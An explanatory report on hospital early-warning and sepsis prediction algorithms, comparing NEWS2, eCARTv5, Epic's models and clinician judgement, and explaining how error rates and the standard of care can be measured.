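# Requirements for hospital early-warning algorithms: matching the standard of care and training clinicians to challenge alerts

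## How hospital early-warning alerts work

A hospital early-warning system is a score or algorithm that estimates how likely a patient is to become seriously worse in the near future, together with the alerts it sends to staff. The simplest kind is a paper chart on which a nurse adds up points for pulse, breathing and a few other signs. The newer kind runs inside the electronic patient record and recalculates whenever somebody enters a measurement or the laboratory posts a result. (One well-known example, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes with the record software of the US company Epic.)

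Proposals for governing early-warning systems include a requirement that their error rates be no higher than those of the care they replace or supplement. They would also require hospitals to train clinicians to challenge alerts and give them the authority to do so. What a hospital must do to meet each requirement depends on what the alert predicts and how staff have to respond to it.

### Deterioration and sepsis

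*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 5% of patients on ordinary wards deteriorate, meaning they get seriously worse. Researchers measure deterioration by counting specific events. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (Mann, Good and colleagues, 2021), a review of 46 publications, defines it as unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Transfer depends partly on someone judging that the patient needs it and on a bed being available. The warning signs often appear about a day ahead, according to Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, and staff sometimes miss them.

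Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is one common route to deterioration. *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, reports that about 1.7 million adults a year in the United States have sepsis during a hospital stay, and that 350,000 of those stays end in death or discharge to a hospice. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to recognise sepsis early, but no single test can establish whether a patient has it. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) treat sepsis as a clinical diagnosis, and doctors can rarely confirm an infection before they have to decide about antibiotics. Clinicians who receive a sepsis alert therefore often cannot verify it on the spot. An alert for general deterioration is easier to check afterwards, by looking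 at whether the patient went to intensive care.

### Scores that a nurse can add up

The best-known hand-calculated tool is the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which the Royal College of Physicians in London launched in 2012 and revised in 2017 as NEWS2. NHS England recommends it for adults in all its hospitals. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a nurse records six signs (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and consciousness or new confusion), scores each from 0 to 3 according to how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

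A 70-year-old woman, two days after bowel surgery, might breathe 22 times a minute (2 points), have an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air (1), a systolic pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1), and be fully alert (0). Her total is 6 under the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). None of these readings is very alarming alone, which is why it helps to add up the points. If a nurse gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%, she loses the point for saturation but gains two for receiving oxygen, so her total rises to 7.

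Each total score has a recommended response. The levels below follow the Royal College of Physicians' report and its one-page chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

| NEWS2 total | Observations at least | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every 12 hours | routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | every 4–6 hours | a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
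| 3 points on any one sign | every hour | a ward doctor reviews the patient urgently |
| 5–6 | every hour | a clinician skilled in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | continuously | a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment, and usually moves the patient to a higher-dependency area |

A total score of 5 or more in a patient who has or may have an infection should also prompt clinicians to "think sepsis". Under supplementary guidance from the Royal College of Physicians, someone competent should be at the bedside within 30 minutes, and a senior clinician within 60 minutes if the patient has not improved. The College describes the score as an aid to clinical judgement and says that concern about a patient should always override it when a professional thinks escalation is necessary. This covers a nurse who is more worried than the score warrants, but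 not one who is less worried.

The SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria are older and cruder. *CMS Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock Quick Reference* (2023) summarises the version that US hospitals use for quality reporting, in which the four criteria are a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90, a breathing rate above 20, and an abnormal white blood cell count. Meeting two or more counts as a positive screen. A healthy person who has just run up the stairs meets two, and the woman after surgery meets three even without a white cell count. SCCM still recommends NEWS, NEWS2, SIRS or a NEWS-like score called MEWS over qSOFA, a quick three-item bedside check, as a single screening tool.

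An early-warning alert helps a patient only if someone responds to it. In the 1990s, hospitals began to set up rapid response teams to bring intensive care skills to deteriorating patients on wards. Mann and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as having two limbs, one that recognises deterioration and one that responds to it. An early-warning system belongs to the recognition limb. Better recognition is of little use if the response team is busy elsewhere, so the Royal College wants these teams available around the clock and free of other duties.

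### What machine learning changes

NEWS2 uses seven inputs, while eCARTv5, the algorithm that Churpek and colleagues tested, uses 97, including age, laboratory results, time of day, nurses' notes on skin and mobility, and trends in many measurements. The researchers fitted eCARTv5 to 901,491 past admissions using gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The four most important inputs were still familiar measures of physiology and treatment: the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, the oxygen the patient was receiving, the lowest blood pressure and the heart rate.

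A NEWS2 total is based on vital signs at one moment, so it doesn't account for trends. Joshi and colleagues point out that NEWS2 will keep triggering for a patient who always breathes fast because of chronic lung disease, even when nothing has changed. Their model, built at an NHS trust in Wigan, uses the minimum, maximum and change in each vital sign over the previous 12 hours. Some inputs also reflect what clinicians already suspect. Doctors tend to order a lactate test (lactate rises in the blood when the body is under severe stress) only for patients who worry them, so Churpek's group stopped using a lactate result after 24 hours instead of carrying it forward indefinitely.

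The scores also differ in how often they are updated. A nurse may calculate NEWS2 only twice a day for a patient who looks well. The eCARTv5 software produced a new score whenever a new observation reached the patient's record. In live testing at 21 hospitals, the median number of observations per stay was 74, and the median stay was 65 hours.

The system alerts staff when a patient's score reaches the alert threshold. NEWS2 has national thresholds, which the College wants kept unchanged. With a machine-learning score, somebody has to choose the threshold. eCARTv5 runs from 0 to 100, and Churpek and colleagues tested a moderate-risk threshold of 93 and a high-risk one of 97. Of the readings at or above 93, 9% came before a death or a transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration. In Wigan, the researchers found that a score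 of 20 on their model performed about as well as a NEWS2 of 7, but they set the amber alert at 50 and the red one at 80 because they wanted fewer and more reliable alerts.

### From data to order

Suppose the woman after surgery is in a hospital that uses such an algorithm. At two in the morning a nurse enters her vital signs. The record system sends them to the algorithm, along with yesterday's blood results where there are no newer ones, and the algorithm returns a new score within moments. The score is over the threshold, so it triggers an alert. Depending on the hospital, the alert goes to the nurse's phone or a doctor's pager, or appears as a banner in the record or on a screen at the nursing station.

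After an alert fires, someone has to check on the patient. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a department where a nurse completes a first assessment within 5 minutes of the electronic alert and the core of the response team reaches the bedside within 15. Staff log when the alarm arrived, when the assessment ended and when the nurse notified the physician. At the bedside, the nurse can learn things that may not be in the record, such as that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, or that her belly is hard and she looks grey. Many hospitals follow a positive sepsis screen with a "code sepsis", a short bedside huddle of doctor, nurse and pharmacist, which SCCM's guidelines suggest on evidence of low certainty.

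If the team thinks the patient has sepsis, it follows a standard set of steps called a bundle. US hospitals report on one version, SEP-1, to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal body that runs public health insurance. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) lists the steps. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate, draw blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics and, if blood pressure is low or lactate is high, infuse at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient). Within six hours, they must measure lactate again if it was raised and, if the patient is in septic shock, start drugs that raise blood pressure and document a second examination. A hospital gets credit for a patient only if it completes every step that applies.

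The clock for SEP-1, a sepsis measure still in force in May 2026, starts when a clinician documents severe sepsis or when the patient meets the last of three criteria. Albritton and Witt (2023), in training slides for hospitals, list these as a documented infection, two or more SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another. An algorithm's alert does not start the clock, but hospitals have a reason to treat it as if it did, because the clock may already be running.

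International guidelines now vary the deadline for antibiotics according to how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026) traces the change in sepsis treatment deadlines from 24 hours in 2004 to one hour in 2018, and then to the 2026 guidelines, which grade each part of the treatment separately. The 2026 guidelines still call for immediate antibiotics, ideally within an hour, for possible septic shock and for probable sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they suggest investigating quickly and giving antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, they suggest waiting and watching. A clinician who follows these guidelines and receives an alert that shows only "sepsis risk high" still has to judge how probable sepsis is.

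A hospital's written rules determine when a prediction becomes an order. In *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen*, a positive screen acts as an order for blood tests. The nurse must notify the physician and start the lactate test and blood cultures, but cannot start antibiotics until a physician orders them. Order sets, which are forms with the usual orders ready to tick, can change which steps happen by default, and staff may not notice. The order set in *Multifaceted interventions to decrease mortality in patients with severe sepsis/septic shock* came with lactate tests already ticked, but the doctor had to choose the antibiotic. Some rules go further and require the nurse to follow the sepsis protocol once the system flags a patient, as at the Sacramento hospital described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*.

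### Counting hits and misses

A hypothetical group of 10,000 admitted patients, 400 of whom deteriorate, illustrates the basic measures. The hospital's existing score flags 2,000 patients, including 200 of the 400 who deteriorate.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

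Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorate whom the system flags in time (200 out of 400, or 50%). Specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate whom it does not flag (7,800 out of 9,600, or 81.25%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the predicted event (200 out of 2,000, or 10%), so staff see nine false alerts for every true one.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the score is. The score classifies 8,000 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or 80%, but a useless system that never flagged anybody would classify 9,600 correctly, or 96%. PPV can also mislead, because it depends on how common deterioration is. If only 200 of the 10,000 patients deteriorated and the score kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would drop to about 5%.

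Raising the threshold usually improves PPV but lowers sensitivity. When Churpek and colleagues raised the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7, its PPV rose from 5.4% to 9.9% and its sensitivity fell from 49.7% to 28.0%. They counted individual readings, not patients, so these figures are not directly comparable with the invented percentages. Researchers use the AUROC to describe a score's performance independently of any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates scores higher than a randomly chosen one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. In the same data, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.766 and eCARTv5 had 0.834. The AUROC does not show how many alerts a ward will get, because that depends on the threshold.

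### Replacing a protocol or adding to it

The requirement about errors refers to care that a system replaces or supplements, and these two cases differ. Suppose a new algorithm, like the existing score, flags 2,000 of the 10,000 patients and catches 200 of the 400, but 50 of those 200 are patients the existing score misses.

If the hospital switches the old score off, sensitivity, specificity and PPV stay the same, but 50 patients who would have had a warning lose it and 50 others gain one. If the hospital keeps both systems, staff catch 250 of the 400, which raises sensitivity to 62.5%, but they also have more alerts to answer. If half of the new algorithm's flags fall on patients whom the old score also flags, the two systems together flag 3,000 patients, and their combined PPV falls to 8.3%. On paper, adding a system can never lower the number of patients flagged correctly, but the extra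 alerts can wear out the staff who answer them.

Whether a hospital keeps NEWS2 running alongside the algorithm also affects how clinicians can challenge the algorithm. While NEWS2 is in use, a nurse who doubts the algorithm can point to a second score and the national protocol that goes with it. Once the hospital has withdrawn NEWS2, she has to rely on what she can see at the bedside and whatever authority the hospital gives her to act on it.

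## Which standard of care is the comparison

People use "the standard of care" to mean at least four things, and an early-warning system can meet one but not another. Someone therefore has to decide which meaning applies before a hospital can check whether its system meets the standard.

In law, the standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. A court applies it to one person's treatment of one patient, usually after something has gone wrong, to help decide who is liable. The standard doesn't specify an error rate. Competent doctors miss some cases of sepsis, and a court can find that a doctor acted reasonably without knowing how many cases doctors miss in general. A hospital therefore can't test whether an algorithm meets the legal standard by running it on last year's patients.

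By "standard of care", people who run hospitals more often mean the written protocol or score that staff should follow. In England this is NEWS2, which NHS England now mandates in acute hospitals and the ambulance service, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. Elsewhere it may be SIRS, MEWS or the hospital's own rules. Because a score has a fixed threshold, researchers can apply it to old records and count the patients it would have flagged. That count describes the protocol as written, but patients get worse care than the protocol sets out if nurses are too busy to take all the observations at night.

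The phrase can also mean what staff detect without any score, by looking at patients and talking to them. Or it can mean the best alternative the hospital could have installed, whether a free score or a rival company's algorithm.

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the woman with a NEWS2 total of 6 after bowel surgery. Suppose a new algorithm flags her at two in the morning, when the nurse enters her vital signs. NEWS2 calls for an urgent assessment at the same moment, so the algorithm has matched the protocol. But it was slower than the staff if the nurse had been worried since midnight and had already phoned the doctor, and slower than the best alternative if a better algorithm would have flagged her at ten the previous evening. A court would ask only whether the people looking after her acted competently given what they knew.

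### Six scores on the same patients

Hospitals have had little evidence for choosing between scores, because researchers have seldom tested them on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System from 2019 to 2023. Three were simple scores (NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS). The others were commercial algorithms: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index, and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic's record software and is the most widely available of such scores. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or went straight from a ward to intensive care.

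The researchers aligned the scores in time and drew one reading at random from each stay, repeating the draw 100 times, so that patients with hundreds of readings did not dominate the AUROCs. To compare alerts, they chose the threshold for each other score that came closest to the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, which caught about half of the readings taken within 24 hours before a deterioration. For high-risk alerts, they matched each score's specificity to that of a NEWS of 7. If two scores have the same sensitivity, the one with the higher PPV gives staff fewer false alerts.

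| Score | AUROC | PPV at the sensitivity of NEWS 5 | PPV at the specificity of NEWS 7 | Median warning at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

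(MEWS takes only whole numbers, and its nearest threshold had a sensitivity of 44% where the others had 50% to 52%, so its 8.2% is flattering.)

Whether the Epic Deterioration Index matches the standard of care depends on which score in the table a hospital treats as that standard. Its AUROC was higher than that of MEWS at six of the seven campuses and lower than that of NEWS at all seven. A hospital that uses MEWS could truthfully report that the Epic index beats its current protocol, but one that uses NEWS, which is free, would be switching to a worse score. The result against MEWS also depends on the measure, because at the higher threshold MEWS had the better PPV and caught slightly more of the readings before a deterioration (27.6% against 24.2%).

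Staff get alerts about patients, so counting hospital stays is also useful. At the lower threshold, NEWS flagged 115,301 stays, including 14,055 of the 16,693 in which the patient deteriorated. The Epic index flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorations. eCARTv5 flagged 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and caught 66 fewer deteriorations, with a median warning of 22 hours, compared with 31 for NEWS.

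Most people would accept that trade. But at this threshold, eCARTv5 would fail a strict rule that no error rate may be worse than the comparator's, because of those 66 patients. This is why researchers usually agree on a non-inferiority margin (the largest loss they will accept) before they start. The problem doesn't arise at the higher threshold, where eCARTv5 caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagged 4,809 fewer stays.

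These results warrant some caution, partly because at least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Also, the Epic and Rothman scores ran live and clinicians could see them, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards from the records. A visible score can change what happens to patients. If staff act on it and prevent a deterioration, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. If it leads them to send a patient to intensive care, the warning looks correct whether or not the patient needed to go. Edelson and colleagues are somewhat reassured because they found the same pattern at campuses that sent alerts to nurses' phones and at those that did not.

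At other hospitals, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS, in studies from the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University that Edelson's group discuss. The Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations, and staff who could see the Epic score may have made some of those calls because of it. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Michigan study, compared the Epic index with the university's own model. On ward patients without COVID-19, the Epic index had an AUROC of 0.763 and the local model 0.819. So at Michigan, the Epic index seems to meet the standard of care if the comparison is NEWS, but not if it is the best model available there.

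### Using NEWS as a common yardstick

eCARTv5 has done well outside Yale too. Churpek and colleagues trained it on patients in Illinois and then tested it at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. In live running on 205,946 admissions its AUROC was 0.828, against 0.767 for NEWS, and it beat NEWS in each of the three health systems. On older records from the same hospitals, it also beat NEWS in every group of patients they examined, by age, sex, race and illness. At its high-risk threshold it caught 38.6% of the readings before a deterioration, with a PPV of 14.2%, both well above the figures for a NEWS of 7.

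AUROCs varied considerably between health systems, however. In the older records, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.808 in one health system, and eCARTv5 had 0.807 in another, where staff seem to have recorded breathing rates less often. Someone who took the two numbers from separate papers would conclude that eCARTv5 was no better than NEWS, although it was clearly better in both places. A hospital therefore has to run the comparator on its own patients, over the same period as the new algorithm, rather than rely on a published figure for NEWS.

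Edelson's group propose NEWS as the standard comparator for all such systems because anyone can use it, it performs well, and it has two established thresholds to match against. They chose the original version over NEWS2 because the revision has not been shown to separate high-risk from low-risk patients any better. Churpek's group give the more practical reason that NEWS2 has two scales for oxygen saturation and a clinician has to decide at the time which one applies.

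The other option is to set a fixed minimum for performance. Edelson and colleagues discuss a proposal from University of Minnesota researchers for a sensitivity of at least 50% at the moderate-risk threshold and a PPV of at least 10% at the high-risk threshold. A fixed minimum is simpler to write into a contract, but it doesn't adjust for how hard outcomes are to predict at a given hospital. NEWS met both minimums at Yale but would have narrowly missed both in Churpek's data, with a sensitivity of 49.7% and a PPV of 9.9%.

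NEWS is also hard to beat with another simple score. The review *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or outperformed 36 other early-warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. A hospital that compares a new algorithm with NEWS or NEWS2 is therefore using something close to the best free alternative.

### A small gain in Denmark

An algorithm's improvement over NEWS depends partly on what it has to predict. A study of 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023 looked only at death within 24 hours. It appeared first as the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* and then in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The researchers built a gradient-boosted model from vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and a numerical summary of each patient's medical history. They also tried to correct for treatment, because a correct warning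 would otherwise count as a false alarm if doctors then saved the patient.

In the preprint, the model had an AUROC of 0.932 and NEWS had 0.902. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a score flags correctly and subtracts the false alerts, weighted by how harmful a false alert is relative to a missed case. By this measure, the model's advantage over NEWS was at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients.

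The published version covers 2,080,765 hospital stays and gives a nearly identical result. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) breaks down the published figures by level of risk. Overall, the largest gain over NEWS was 1.9 more deaths correctly identified per 10,000 patients, or about one in 5,300. It was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000, or about one in 128, among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

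Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex algorithms for patients who are already unstable. That is reasonable as far as prediction goes, but a NEWS of 7 already requires an emergency assessment. The model's gains are mostly among patients whom somebody should be seeing anyway. It may help a team with several such patients decide whom to see first, but that is a smaller job than finding patients nobody has noticed. A hospital that follows Yesil's advice would also have to keep running NEWS to identify high-risk patients.

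The Danish researchers also tested a shortened NEWS that leaves out blood pressure and temperature. It made at most 1.7 fewer correct identifications per 10,000 patients than full NEWS, and they estimate in the preprint that it would save about three minutes per patient encounter, or the working time of 98 full-time staff a year. Adding age and sex to the short version raised its AUROC to 0.908, slightly above that of full NEWS. So for many patients, the best alternative to the current protocol may be a quicker score. It would be a bad choice for the sickest patients, because among those with a NEWS of 7 or more, the short version made 60.2 fewer correct identifications per 10,000.

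The Yale results look much better for machine learning. At the higher threshold, eCARTv5 caught about 41 extra cases per 10,000 stays. But the two studies tested different algorithms and counted different outcomes. The Yale researchers counted transfers to intensive care as deterioration, and these were more common there than deaths, while the Danish researchers left them out. An early-warning system should find patients who will soon need intensive care and will survive because of it, so the Danish study probably understates what a good algorithm can add. It does show that a clearly higher AUROC can come with very little practical gain.

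### Clinicians without a score

All of these studies compare one score with another. They don't show whether any of the scores found patients whom staff had not already noticed, which matters because even a perfectly accurate alert adds nothing if the nurse has already called the doctor. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study.

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) measured how well doctors predict sepsis unaided. In the emergency department of a city teaching hospital, researchers asked the senior physician to rate the likelihood that a critically ill patient had sepsis, from 0 to 100, at 15 and 60 minutes after the patient arrived. The study included 59 physicians and 2,484 encounters, of which 275 (11%) ended with a discharge diagnosis of sepsis.

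The physicians' ratings at 15 minutes had an AUROC of 0.90. SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA (a longer score of organ function) each had 0.67, and MEWS had 0.66. The researchers also built a machine-learning model, which had 0.84 with the advantage of being trained on the same department's patients. The model easily meets the standard of care if that standard is the screening tool in use, but not if it is the physician at the bedside.

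Taming the SRU's *Sniffing out Sepsis* reports that physicians had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 84.9% at 15 minutes. With sepsis in 11% of patients, that gives a PPV of about 40%. The physicians also had information that the scores lacked, since they had at least seen the patient by then. According to Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, the records 15 minutes after arrival held enough data to calculate MEWS for 59% of patients, SIRS for 7% and SOFA for 2%.

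Morgenstern says he dislikes decision tools, but he still finds several weaknesses in the study. It judged physicians against the diagnosis at discharge, and some patients may have developed sepsis days after the physician rated them. Ten patients whom physicians had thought unlikely to have sepsis were ultimately diagnosed with it, but all ten had received antibiotics in the emergency department, so it isn't clear that the physicians missed them in any way that mattered. Both points suggest that the physicians did even better than the figures show. But a researcher who asked about sepsis may have reminded a busy doctor to consider it, in which case the doctor's judgement was not quite unaided.

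The biggest limit is the setting, because how much staff detect unaided depends on who is looking and how often. These patients were so obviously ill that staff had taken them straight to a resuscitation area, where a senior doctor was standing beside them. A patient on an ordinary ward at night may not see a doctor for hours, and the nurse may be looking after several others.

Results from other settings are less favourable to clinicians. *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality*, a systematic review, includes a 2012 study in which ambulance crews relying on their own judgement recognised 62% of critical illness, with a specificity of 94%. Adding MEWS caught more cases but also raised more false alarms. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a trial of an emergency-department risk score in which the algorithm predicted patients' outcomes at least as well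 as clinicians' intuition did. The score changed the treatment plan for only one patient out of 644, which suggests that it seldom gave clinicians information they could use.

Nurses' judgement is harder to measure because much of it is never recorded. Hospitals can record some of it with the Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score, which turns nurses' concerns about a patient into a number. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* cites several studies in which the score improved the identification of patients at risk. A hospital that records worry this way could compare an algorithm with its own nurses' judgement. Most comparisons leave that judgement out, which makes the algorithm's contribution look larger than it is.

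### The BioButton pilot at UC Davis

UC Davis Health in California made that comparison informally when it used the BioButton, a small sensor that sticks to a patient's chest and continuously tracks heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature. In November 2023 the sensor's maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), announced that the hospital would use it for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients, and called the programme "transformational". The hospital stopped using the device after about a year.

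In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a union representative, said the device's alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. She often followed them up and found nothing. When patients were really sick, she said, nurses noticed much faster than the device did. She also doubted that it could detect bleeding in the brain early, as the hospital had told nurses to expect. The first signs of such bleeding are drowsiness, slurred speech and poor balance, and the device measures none of them.

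UC Davis Health, however, told the magazine that it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring.

The two accounts agree on the outcome, but Beebe compared the device with nurses, while the hospital compared it with its existing monitoring, which includes both machines and the people who watch them. Neither gave figures, so an outsider can't tell how many deteriorations the device caught first, if any. Beebe's account may reflect her unit more than the BioButton, since she had worked at UC Davis for 17 years and everyone expected her unit's patients to become ill.

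Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, reached the opposite conclusion and uses the BioButton for all patients outside intensive care. Sarah Pletcher, one of its vice presidents, said in Fortune (2024) that patients do better because the hospital no longer has to wait for the bedside team to notice a problem. Both hospitals could be right, since staff on a general ward have less time to watch each patient than staff on a transplant unit.

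The union National Nurses United worries that hospitals buy such devices to save on labour. If it is right, the care they are compared with can get worse after the purchase. For example, if a ward cuts its nurses' rounds because it has sensors, a year later the sensors will be catching many problems before the nurses do. The fair comparison is with the rounds the ward had before the cut.

### When the local protocol is weak

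A hospital that compares a new system with its own protocol may be setting a very easy test. The test would be easiest at the hospitals with the worst protocols, and a supplier could choose those hospitals for its trials. The Epic Deterioration Index would look like an improvement at a hospital that uses MEWS, and the machine-learning model in the Knack study would look excellent at one that uses SIRS.

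The usual reply is that patients at that hospital would otherwise get the weak protocol. They gain nothing from a better score that their hospital doesn't use. A study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, where the Epic index alerted rapid response teams, offers some support for this view. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18% (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). The same index did worse than NEWS at every Yale campus, so a rule against installing any system weaker than NEWS could have kept it out of the RWJBarnabas hospitals.

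The New Jersey result can't show that the index was the right choice, though, because the alerts went to teams who could act on them, and the same teams might have done as well or better with alerts from NEWS. The reply also holds only if the hospital's only options are the new system and the old protocol. That may be true when the alternative is eCARTv5 or another commercial algorithm that the hospital can't afford, but it is rarely true when the alternative is NEWS, which any hospital can use. A hospital that is already changing its software, wards and training to bring in an algorithm could have brought in NEWS with less effort.

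Hospitals can test a new system against both current local practice and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The comparison with local practice, including what nurses and doctors pick up on their own, shows whether the new system will make patients safer. Running NEWS on the same patients shows whether the hospital could have got the same improvement for free. If the system beats local practice but performs worse than NEWS, it is better than no change, but the hospital should install NEWS instead.

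## How to count an alert system's errors

A hospital that tests a new system against NEWS, or against its own staff, has to count the errors on both sides, and the result depends heavily on how it counts them. Researchers at the University of Michigan calculated the AUROC of one sepsis algorithm three times on the same hospital stays, changing only which of its predictions they counted. They got 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47. The first figure looks excellent, and the last is slightly worse than guessing.

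That algorithm was the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each adult patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. To get an error rate from these scores, someone has to decide what counts as sepsis, whether to count patients or individual predictions, how soon sepsis must follow an alert, and whether to count predictions made after clinicians already suspect sepsis. Published figures for the model differ on all four points, which explains much of the argument about it.

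### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the weighted inputs to produce one score. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and told customers that its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it with little independent evidence of its accuracy.

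*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Its positive predictive value was about 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

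The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an explanation for the gap from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the CDC and Medicare. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently from his team's.

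Some news reports misread the new figure. MedCity News (2021) wrote that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, but an AUROC of 0.63 measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients by risk. At the threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, compared with 93% if it had never alerted anyone.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. The point about thresholds is fair for PPV and sensitivity, although the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.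 But it can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at 6.

Epic and the researchers cited the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. Epic said its model would probably have kept these patients from being missed. The researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

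The right reading depends on whether the model replaces clinicians' vigilance or adds to it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still got antibiotics in time. Clinicians therefore treated about two-thirds of all the sepsis cases in time, while the model flagged one-third. The model would have been far worse than the care it replaced, but as a supplement it might have helped up to 183 patients, with about 38 patients flagged for each one helped. This comparison covers only one kind of error, because it leaves out how many patients without sepsis the clinicians also treated.

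### How clinicians' orders become inputs

Suppose the nurse looking after the woman who had bowel surgery becomes worried at midnight and phones the doctor. At 12:30 the doctor orders a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics. The algorithm picks up the orders from her record, and at 12:45 her score crosses the alert threshold. At 2:00 her blood results come back and she meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time of sepsis will record a correct warning, 75 minutes early, even though the nurse and the doctor learned nothing from it.

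Version 1 was vulnerable to this problem because it used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such data can make an algorithm very accurate but reach the record too late to help anyone start treatment sooner.

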